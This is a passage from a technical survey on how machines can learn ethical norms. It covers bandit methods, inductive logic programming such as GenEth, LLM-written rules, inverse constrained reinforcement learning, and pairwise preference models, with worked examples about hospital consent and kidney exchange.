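The same researchers tested the method on data about warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to get right. The system received 39 features of each patient, such as age and other drugs, and earned a reward for choosing the correct dose out of low, medium and high. The researchers then added a "no dose" option and two invented features, which they assigned to patients at random. The norm forbade giving the drug to anyone with both features. Choosing "no dose" never earned a reward, so obeying the norm always meant giving up a reward.

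In the warfarin experiment, with 50,000 teaching examples and a weight of σ = 0.25, the system's regret was about the same as that of a system with the norm built in, but it broke the norm about 1,500 times in 20,000 trials. In the film experiment, the same weight and the same number of random teaching examples led to about 7 violations in 50,000 trials. The difference is probably due to the alternatives available. If one user may not see a film, there is usually another who may and who would like it, but when a patient must not take warfarin, the system has no other way to earn the reward. The committee's choice resembles the film case if Clinic is nearly as popular as Records, and the warfarin case if the members care only about Records.

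The experiments show that the method can recover a simple and consistent rule, since the researchers constructed both norms and the teacher applied them without error, but not that it can learn what real parents or doctors would allow. The method also needs far more answers from its teacher than most groups could provide. In the film experiment, even 5,000 answers, or fifty per user, left 177 violations, while the foundation has only thirty marked proposals.

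### Learning rules from a few cases

Inductive logic programming can work with much smaller sets of cases. It starts from background knowledge B and sets of positive and negative examples, and searches for rules H that, together with B, imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. The designer limits the search with mode declarations, which list the facts that may appear in a rule.

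*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a way to teach a customer service chatbot which answers are unethical. A company's code of conduct may require honesty but rarely specifies which sales claims are dishonest. A trainer therefore enters example answers, each marked ethical or unethical, and the program revises its rule as new cases are added.

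| Case | What the answer did | Verdict | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Made a claim that had supporting evidence | Acceptable | An answer without evidence is unethical |
| 3 | Exploited emotions and spread a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| 4 | Exploited emotions but spread no false belief | Acceptable | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |
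| 5 | Did neither | Acceptable | No change |

The first case alone doesn't require any conditions, so the program's initial rule classifies every answer as unethical. The second case contradicts that rule, so the program finds a recorded fact that distinguishes the first case from the second (the lack of evidence) and adds it as a condition. Case 4 shows that exploiting emotions isn't enough to make an answer unethical, so the new part of the rule mentions only false belief.

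This illustration uses a handful of invented cases, and the chatbot had not yet taken part in real chats, but it shows how much the result can depend on one example. If the trainer had marked case 4 unethical, a rule about emotions would have fit the cases at least as well as one about false beliefs.

### GenEth and conflicts between duties

Norms often have to cover cases where two duties conflict. Anderson and Anderson (2014) built GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts how to resolve such conflicts. In their main example, a car that can take control from its driver has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

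For each case, an ethicist gives each action a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and decides which action is better. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. For instance, if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the differences are +2 for staying in the lane and −2 for autonomy.

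The learned principle is a list of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for every duty:

$$a_1 \text{ is preferable to } a_2 \iff \bigvee_j \bigwedge_i \left(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\right)$$

Here Δdᵢ is the difference on duty i, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the minimum that clause j requires. A single satisfied clause is enough.

1. The program starts with one clause whose minimums are so low that every comparison satisfies it. It also reverses each case to get a negative example, in which the worse action wrongly comes out ahead.
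2. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control. The difference is +2 on autonomy and 0 on the other duties. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the reversed case.
3. The drifting driver doesn't fit this clause, because the difference on autonomy is −2. The program tightens the clause to require at least −1 on lane as well, and adds a new clause that requires only +1 on lane.
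4. It repeats the process until the principle covers every case and no reversed case.

Under one of the clauses learned after six cases, an action is preferable if it better keeps to the speed limit and is at most one step worse at preventing harm. This clause therefore allows the car to slow down a driver who is speeding for no reason, but not one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. Anderson and Anderson had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture this kind of relationship between duties. The bandit's norm score is a weighted sum of features, so it has a similar limitation.

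To test the program, they put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Because 60% of the questions came from the program's own training cases, the overall figure is weaker evidence about new dilemmas than it seems. The program never disagreed with a majority of the ethicists. Disagreement was most common in the domain that asked whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

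### Wrong marks and honest disagreement

People make mistakes when they mark cases. A bandit averages over its examples, so one wrong answer among a thousand should barely move the weights, although the film and warfarin experiments didn't test this. Basic inductive logic programming has to find a rule that fits every case, including those marked wrongly. Newer programs instead penalize a rule for each example it doesn't fit, so an odd case doesn't always force a change in the rule.

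Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, use one of these programs, ILASP, to learn rules from Italian criminal verdicts. They had about 22 verdicts for most groups of legal articles and 70 for the largest. Some verdicts contradicted each other even though neither was a mistake. A court in Bari ruled in 2022 that neck pain was merely pain, while Italy's highest court had treated it as an illness in 2008. One legal maxim gives priority to the later ruling and another to the higher court, so the maxims don't resolve the conflict. The system marks the contradiction and leaves people to resolve it. A penalty would have been unsuitable here because it would have silently discarded one court's view.

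Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 scenarios. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night; 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. Their system groups scenarios by the whole spread of answers and then learns which features, such as an armed attacker, go with each group. It matched the majority's judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% for language models asked directly. With three possible answers, this is a real improvement, but the system is still a long way from producing norms that a foundation could enforce.

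### Missing facts

If the foundation's records don't include whether patients gave consent, a bandit will rely on whatever else separates the acceptable proposals from the unacceptable ones, such as whether they came from a hospital. Its weights don't show that a feature is missing. GenEth can detect the problem only if two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, in which case it prompts the ethicist to add a feature or use a finer scale. A small collection is less likely to contain such a pair.

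A fact can also be missing from a single case. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a later prototype that uses a learned rule against sales slogans that appeal to people's concerns but have nothing to do with the product. In one example, a chatbot calls a product environmentally friendly. The system has no information on whether this claim is relevant, so it treats the claim as irrelevant and flags the answer as unethical. Adding the fact that the claim is relevant removes the flag.

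The choice of assumption also affects the five chatbot cases above. Cases 3, 4 and 5 don't mention evidence. If the program assumes that there was none, its final rule classifies cases 4 and 5 as unacceptable, although the trainer marked them acceptable. If it doesn't assume this, the rule it had after case 2 fails to cover case 3 and should have changed at that point. For the foundation, it would be a cautious default to treat a proposal that doesn't mention consent as lacking it, but somebody has to choose that default.

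### What readable rules make possible

Anyone can read GenEth's driving principle and look for gaps. One clause ranks an action higher if it is better at staying in lane, and another does so if it is better at preventing harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the harm clause supports letting the driver swerve and the lane clause supports taking control to stay in lane, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six training cases involved a conflict between these two duties. An ethicist who notices the gap can add a case to fill it. Finding the same gap in a bandit's weights would require testing the bandit on an example where the duties conflict.

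A readable rule can still be wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a method that learned graphs of arguments for and against a decision from 200 dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should save. Two versions of the method each reached 98.4% accuracy on test cases. In one version's graph, nothing can override the fact that the people saved were crossing legally, while the other version's graph allows exceptions. Since the two versions were equally accurate, the test cases gave no reason to prefer either rule.

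Learning readable rules also requires someone to translate each case into logical facts, and Dovier and colleagues describe their manual encoding of the law as a possible bottleneck. The search can also take a lot of time and memory. For the articles on beatings and personal injury, ILASP took a quarter of a second to search 21 candidate rules written by hand, and more than nine minutes to generate and search 93,996. For some other groups of articles, generating the candidates automatically would have required more memory than the computer had.

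### Language models that write the rules

A language model can propose a rule without searching through a list of candidates. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, show a model up to 100 marked cases at a time and ask for one rule, written as a short program. Their system, CLIPPER, checks the rule against all the training cases and gives it a weight:

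$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{p + \epsilon}{q + \epsilon}$$

Here p is the share of the weighted cases that the rule covers correctly, q is the share it covers wrongly, and ε is a small constant. A rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.02 gets a weight of about 1.15. If q rises to 0.10, the weight falls to about 0.35, so contrary cases weaken a rule without necessarily removing it. CLIPPER then gives more weight to the cases its rules get wrong and requests another rule. This helps it find exceptions, but it also gives more weight to wrongly marked cases. *RuleChef* (2026) guards against fitting such errors by accepting a change only if the rules improve on cases held back from learning.

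The eight main datasets for CLIPPER covered subjects such as income and reoffending, not ethical verdicts. With 1,200 training cases and the same samples of 100, CLIPPER misclassified 22.5% of test cases, compared with 23.4% for a classic rule learner. Without extra statistics about the data, it beat the classic learner's full version only with up to about 500 training cases. Its rule sets stayed short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the setting, and can be applied without a language model.

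Other systems keep the rules in plain language. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had language models learn what counts as private information from 160 marked documents in each of three fields, which is close to what the foundation would need to recognise personal records. The system was measured by F1, which combines the share of private phrases it found with the share of its marked phrases that were private. It scored 67.3 out of 100 on legal documents but only 26.7 on health care documents, where the best existing tool scored 12.0. One of the learned health rules marks specific types of heart failure as private but not general medical conditions. A hospital could read that rule and object to it. But a model still has to apply the rule, and may interpret it differently from the hospital.

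*RLIE* (2025), which combines rules written by a language model with learned weights, warns that such rules can encode biases or accidental patterns in the data. The model's prior knowledge is another source of error. Kumar and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's advantage to background knowledge, and tested this by replacing feature names with arbitrary labels and measuring the change in errors. Given thirty marked proposals and a column headed "consent", a model might write a sensible consent rule based more on its prior knowledge than on the committee's verdicts. Repeating the exercise with a meaningless heading would show how much of the rule the verdicts support.

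## Inferring constraints from how people act

Sometimes nobody has marked any cases, and the only evidence is a record of what people did. Suppose the foundation knows only how ten hospitals ran earlier projects that used patients' files. All ten asked their patients for consent, even though skipping that step would have been the fastest way to start. When people pass up a shortcut that would have helped them, they are probably following a rule against it.

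*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for robots based on this idea. The program takes demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of actions by someone assumed to be following the norm, and the quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimize. It samples ways of doing the same task that would reduce this quantity further, and treats them as unsafe because the demonstrator avoided them. It then searches for a forbidden region that every demonstration avoids and every sampled alternative enters. Often several regions fit, so a method also needs a way to choose among them.

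### Decision processes with a reward and a budget

Most of this research describes a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. For a hospital, the state might be the stage a project has reached, the actions might include posting consent letters, and each month of delay might reduce the reward by one unit. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

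A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a budget α:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \alpha$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that can make later steps count for less. If skipping consent has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a budget of 0 makes consent a hard constraint. With a budget of 0.1 and no discounting, a hospital can skip consent in one project out of ten.

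Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Constraint inference narrows the problem by taking the reward as known and looking only for constraints that would explain the difference between what people did and what would have maximised that reward.

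### Which constraint best explains the record

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by how likely each one makes the demonstrations. They use the maximum-entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which people usually choose well but not always. The probability of a course of action ξ under a set of constraints C is

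$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

R(ξ) is the total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every course of action that C allows. Suppose the hospitals have four ways to start a project, and the reward for each is minus the number of months it takes.

| Way to start | Months | Expected share if nothing is forbidden | Expected share if skipping is forbidden | Hospitals that did it |
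|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip consent | 2 | 66% | 0% | 0 |
| Ask by letter | 3 | 24% | 73% | 7 |
| Ask in person | 4 | 9% | 27% | 3 |
| Hire an agency to ask | 8 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0 |

If nothing forbade skipping consent, the chance that none of ten hospitals would skip it would be about 1 in 55,000. Adding the constraint makes the hospitals' record about 55,000 times as likely. In general, the best constraint is the one that rules out behaviour with the highest total probability on the unconstrained task, without ruling out anything that a demonstrator did.

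Taken literally, this standard forbids too much, because the highest-scoring set of constraints always forbids everything that nobody did. Once skipping is forbidden, for example, also forbidding the agency makes the record another 5% more likely, simply because no hospital hired one. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and observed behaviour, which is zero when the two match. Forbidding skipping reduces the divergence by 1.09, while forbidding the agency reduces it by 0.005. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, the program would accept the first constraint and reject the second.

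Adding constraints one by one is also a shortcut, but a fairly safe one, because the chosen set provably rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The first test used 100 simulated journeys from one corner of a nine-by-nine grid to another. The program found constraints on a cell colour, a direction of movement and particular cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because journeys to the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program found the obstacle's centre but missed some of its other squares, and it wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

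### Penalties instead of prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. In the hospital example, if one of the ten hospitals had skipped consent during an outbreak, the program could not have learned the consent norm that the other nine followed.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, removed this requirement. (The team includes Rossi, Mattei and Venable, who also worked on the CP-net distances.) Their method, MESC-IRL, learns a penalty for each feature of a step, such as the cell, the direction of movement or the colour. The reward that explains people's behaviour is the known reward minus the learned penalty:

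$$R^C = R^N - R^R, \qquad \omega^C = \omega^N - \omega^R$$

R^N is the known or "nominal" reward and R^R is the penalty. Each is a weighted sum of the features φ, so the weights ω subtract in the same way. The method looks for the penalty weights that make the demonstrations most likely, where the probability of a course of action τ is approximately

$$P(\tau \mid \omega^C) \approx \frac{e^{\,\omega^C \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(\omega^C)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

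The product accounts for chance, such as a letter that gets lost. To improve the weights, the program follows the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for a single demonstration, or an average over several, is

$$\nabla_{\omega^R} \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi]$$

The penalty on a feature rises if the model predicts that feature more often than people showed it. With no penalty, the model predicts that 66% of hospitals will skip consent. If only 10% did, the penalty on skipping rises to about 2.9, where the model's prediction matches that rate. The hospitals behaved as though skipping consent delayed them by an extra 2.9 months. If none had skipped it, no finite penalty would match the record exactly, and the penalty would keep growing in smaller and smaller steps.

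Glazier and colleagues also convert penalties into probabilities, so that a user can compare constraints across tasks with different scales:

$$\zeta = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{R^R - \sigma}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_C^2}{2}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ_N and σ_C are the standard deviations of the known and the learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 2σ gives 0.73. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27, which is rather high when the method has found no evidence that something is forbidden. The formula also ignores the number of demonstrations, so a given penalty gets the same probability whether it came from five hospitals or five hundred. It is therefore better to read ζ as a rescaled penalty than as a degree of confidence.

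### The grid-world tests

The tests of MESC-IRL used the same kind of grid, with 81 cells. The penalty was 4 for a straight move, about 5.7 for a diagonal move, and 50 for breaking a constraint. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. In the non-deterministic tests, each action had a 10% chance of failing and producing a random move.

The first comparison used Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no failed actions. Glazier and colleagues drew ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations and treated anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden. MESC-IRL matched the observed behaviour about as well as the older method and produced as many or fewer false positives, meaning reported constraints that don't exist. A cut-off above 0.7 produced fewer false positives but matched the behaviour less well, because the program missed too many constraints.

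The tests for soft constraints used random grids with six blue, six green and six constrained cells, and again used ten sets of 100 demonstrations. A reported constraint counted as false if no constraint existed there and its estimated probability was too high by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, the method almost never reported a false constraint, even when there were few demonstrations and some actions failed.

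These results are less informative about tradeoffs than the word "soft" suggests. A penalty of 50 is equivalent to more than twelve straight moves, and a detour around a single cell usually adds much less than that. The simulated travellers therefore had little reason to break a constraint on purpose, and many of the violations in the non-deterministic grids would have been accidents, unlike a hospital's deliberate choice to skip consent in an outbreak.

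The last test, of transfer, gave the program 50 demonstrations on one grid, then 50 more on a grid with a different layout. Over 50 random grids, a learner that kept its earlier penalties earned more reward, matched the new behaviour better and learned faster than one that started afresh. Part of the advantage may come from having seen twice as many demonstrations. The result also depends on the penalties belonging to features that both grids share, such as blue cells. A penalty on a particular position, such as the cell in row three, may not be useful in a new grid. For the foundation, "no consent" is a feature that could carry over from a hospital to a library.

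A companion paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), added a component that balances the learned constraints against the original goal.

### Options that nobody had a reason to use

Glazier and colleagues counted only false positives, not missed constraints, for two reasons. The earlier method had been tested the same way, so this allowed a direct comparison. Missed constraints can also be a misleading measure. If some cells in the upper left are blocked but no sensible route goes near them, the demonstrations contain no information about them, and it seems unfair to penalize the learner for not finding them.

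That is a good reason not to blame the learner, but the foundation still has cause to worry. A program that reported no constraints would have no false positives. The KL divergence can reveal some omissions, because a program that missed an obstacle in everyone's way would predict the wrong routes. It can't reveal a missing constraint that nobody came near, and a new project may be the first to approach it.

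In the hospital example, using the agency takes eight months, so the model predicts that almost no hospital will do it, whether or not a norm forbids it. Seeing none of the ten hospitals use the agency is therefore almost no evidence of such a norm. Ten thousand hospitals would be enough to detect a difference if the model were exactly right, since it predicts that about 49 of them would use the agency once skipping was forbidden.

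A program still has to treat the unused option as either allowed or forbidden. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this choice explicit by defining a "feasible cost set", the set of cost functions that can explain the expert's behaviour. By convention, researchers look for the smallest set of constraints that explains it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this preference as a penalty on the number of constraints. The convention produces simpler rules, but it also treats whatever the evidence leaves open as allowed, which is a risky default for an ethical norm.

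The opposite default, forbidding everything the expert didn't do, also causes trouble. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning typically does this, and they reduce the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and each task leads the expert through different situations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) goes further by choosing starting points and goals that should produce informative demonstrations. The foundation could similarly ask a hospital how it would run a project for which the agency was the quickest choice.

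### When a habit looks like a prohibition

All of these inferences assume that people would have taken the better option if it were allowed. Suppose the hospitals could also have telephoned patients for consent, which takes two months, but their staff have always sent letters and never thought of telephoning. Telephoning is as fast as skipping consent, and no hospital did either, so the evidence against both is equal and the program would forbid both.

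The strength of the evidence also depends on how carefully the model assumes people choose. Scobee and Sastry represent this with a number, β, that multiplies the reward. At β = 0, people act at random, and as β grows, they approach perfect optimisation. The 1 in 55,000 figure assumes β = 1. If a month of delay mattered only a tenth as much to the hospitals (β = 0.1), the chance that all ten would ask for consent even if nothing forbade the shortcut would be about 1 in 38.

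Both figures also depend on the ten hospitals being independent. If they all copied their procedure from the same manual, the record would contain something closer to one decision than ten, and the program would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state that if an expert's behaviour is the best that the constraints allow, any alternative with a higher total reward must break a constraint somewhere. That total has to include the reward still achievable afterwards, because a step with a high immediate reward may lead to lower rewards later. If the expert isn't optimal, a better alternative may be something the expert overlooked. Zhang and colleagues treat these conditions as an ideal that real demonstrations won't meet exactly.

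Their method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results, and keeps the variants that appear to do better than the expert. These serve as examples of probable violations, so nobody has to break the constraint to produce them. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those from the main earlier method, ICSDICE, which also needed a set of possibly unsafe behaviour. Violations still happened; on one task, they fell from about 82 steps in a thousand to 15.

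### When the known reward is wrong

MESC-IRL treats anything missing from the known reward as part of the penalty. Suppose hospitals that skip consent receive so many complaints that handling them takes longer than sending letters would have. A hospital that cared only about speed would then ask for consent. If the foundation's reward counts only the months before a project starts, the program will learn a penalty for skipping consent and present it as a norm. The foundation can't tell from the record whether staff respect their patients or want to avoid paperwork.

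Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in their obstacle test by first recording people crossing the empty floor and learning a reward from those walks. They then looked for what had changed. The foundation could do the same if it had records from before the hospitals adopted a consent rule, and if nothing else had changed since. Glazier and colleagues list unknown rewards as a direction for future work. Zhang and colleagues still list the need for a known reward as a limitation in 2026, although they also examine a case where the reward is unknown.

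Learning the reward and the constraints together is harder, because even unlimited data leaves the reward ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only behaviour can tell them apart. One example is potential shaping. Suppose a reward gives a hospital 5 extra points for exporting its files and takes 5 points away at the next stage. Without discounting, every project that exports files ends with the same total as before, so the hospital acts no differently, but someone reading the reward might conclude that the hospital values exporting files for its own sake. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, behaviour determines the reward except for such changes and for the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

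Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that safety constraints can add to the ambiguity, because even this limited guarantee generally fails when they are present. They also explain that, under certain conditions, a constrained task has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty. The right size of penalty depends on the task, so a penalty that can replace a budget in one task may not work in another.

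In the hospital example, a penalty of 2.9 months has the same effect as a budget that lets 10% of hospitals skip consent. Suppose that in another region every way of asking takes three months longer. With the same penalty, the model predicts that 69% of hospitals will skip consent, although the budget would still allow only 10%. This problem didn't arise in MESC-IRL's transfer test because the true constraints were fixed penalties and moves reduced the reward by the same amount in every grid.

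Whether to learn an explicit constraint is a practical choice. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a broad class of constraints for which a slightly modified version of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works as well as more complex methods. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find a tradeoff between reducing complexity and generalising to new environments. Generalising matters more for a committee that expects new kinds of proposals.

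### When the constraint includes the demonstrator's limitations

A separate identifiability problem remains even with a known reward and perfect demonstrators. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out that a careful driver avoids both trees and any combination of position and speed that makes hitting one inevitable. Safe driving therefore looks the same whether the rule is "don't hit a tree" or "don't get into a position where you will hit a tree". They prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers the second rule, which forbids a larger set of states.

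The forbidden region the program learns is larger than the obstacle, by an amount that depends on the vehicle. In one test, two simulated cars drove around a circular obstacle, and one could turn and change speed much more freely than the other. From about 200 demonstrations, the program learned a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. If the more agile car used that region, it would stay further from the obstacle than it needed to.

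Similarly, if a hospital's old software can't remove names after exporting a file, careful staff will never export files. A program that learned from them might forbid exporting, and the foundation would then reject a hospital whose software removes the names safely. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from demonstrators with different abilities and forbidding only what all of them avoid.

### People with different goals or different norms

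The ten hospitals may have different goals. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where demonstrators have different goals but share hard constraints. Its method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learns a set of reward weights for each group, and then adds the constraints that best explain all the demonstrations. It repeats these steps until the results converge.

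The researchers tested the program on a grid with 20 journeys, half by a simulated traveller who likes grass and half by one who likes rocks. Neither could enter water. The program correctly identified water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither traveller had visited them. If the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the program marks cells as forbidden when people merely dislike them.

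On a small grid, MOCI's error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Modeling separate groups seems to explain little of this improvement. In another test over 50 sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a small difference given how much the results varied. Because the researchers knew the true constraints on the grid, they could also measure how many were missed, and the two-group version found about 95% of the forbidden cells. MOCI requires the user to specify the number of groups in advance, and it learns only hard constraints.

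It also relies on everyone having the same constraints. Suppose half the hospitals never skip consent, while the other half have no such norm and skip it 66% of the time. Scobee and Sastry's method would learn nothing about consent, because some demonstrations break the norm. MESC-IRL would learn a penalty of about 1.4 months from the overall skip rate of about a third. This is too low for the first half and too high for the second, and a reader couldn't tell from the penalty that the hospitals disagree.

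In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) also assume that demonstrators share constraints, but they don't require the rewards to be known. They prove that a single penalty can't always explain the behavior of two people who obey the same budget while pursuing different goals. Their method, CoCoRL, instead describes each demonstrator's policy by its expected totals, such as the number of patients contacted and the number of complaints. If two policies stay within every budget, then choosing between them by coin toss does too, because the resulting expected totals are averages of the two policies' totals. CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and picks the best mixture for a new goal.

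This guarantee requires the demonstrators to be safe but not optimal, so a habit can't create a false prohibition in the same way. But if even one hospital broke the norm, its practice would become part of the safe set. CoCoRL excludes any policy outside the mixtures, because such a policy might break some constraint that fits the demonstrations. In a simulated driving task, demonstrations of left and right turns could still teach it to drive straight ahead safely. But a foundation with ten similar hospitals would get a much narrower set, which could exclude a sound project that worked differently from all ten.

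## Learning from experts' and stakeholders' choices between two cases

A record of past behaviour covers only the situations people happened to face. If the foundation asks people directly, it can choose the situations. It might show each committee member two proposals at a time and ask which should get the money first. Researchers like this format because people find it intuitive, and a program can use the answers to score proposals the member has never seen.

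### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a positive score pᵢ and treats every comparison as a contest:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this method with three patients who need a kidney. For each pair of patients, a hundred people choose who should get the kidney. The program finds the scores that make their answers most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, so it can fix patient a's score at 1. Patient b then gets 0.57 and patient c gets 0.40.

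| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63% | 1/(1 + 0.57) = 64% |
| a over c | 72% | 1/(1 + 0.40) = 71% |
| b over c | 58% | 0.57/(0.57 + 0.40) = 59% |

The fit is slightly off because two adjustable scores have to account for three observed percentages.

To score new options, the program needs weights for their features. In the version of the model that uses features, the log of the odds is a weighted sum of the differences between options A and B:

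$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \sum_j \beta_j \left(x_j^A - x_j^B\right)$$

Suppose a reviewer compares pairs of projects that differ only in consent, and picks the one with consent nine times out of ten. The weight on consent is then ln 9, or about 2.2. If the projects differ only in that one serves 1,000 more residents, and the reviewer picks that one six times out of ten, the weight per thousand residents is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In practice several features differ at once, so the program fits all the weights together. It raises a weight when the chosen options have more of that feature than the model predicts, much as MESC-IRL adjusts its penalties.

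With these weights, a project can make up for not asking for consent by serving about 5,400 more residents, a trade-off the reviewer may never have meant to accept.

Choices between pairs also can't show where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable cases. A reviewer who has to choose between two projects that both skip consent will pick the less bad one, and the model will give it the higher score. The committee can therefore use the answers to set an objective or break ties, but it needs other evidence to set a hard constraint.

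### Breaking ties between kidney transplants

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and sometimes several sets are equally large. For example, one patient with blood type A may have a type B donor, while two type B patients each have a type A donor. Only one of the two type B patients can swap with the type A patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that the standard algorithm's choice between them depends on details of the solver. They used people's moral judgements to make that choice instead.

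They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which patient attributes should count and which should not. Age came up 80 times as something that should count, behaviour that affects health 53 times, and general health 44 times. The next attribute, having dependents, came up only 18 times. The survey had given age as an example, which probably inflated its total.

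The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people then chose between all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, which produced 8,092 answers. The program scored the patients in two ways, once with a separate score for each patient and once with a weight for each attribute.

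| Patient | Separate score | Score from attribute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

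In the last column, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to put some of these values beside the wrong patients. The multiplications work in the order used here.) Both columns rank the patients identically, so a weighted sum lost little in this case.

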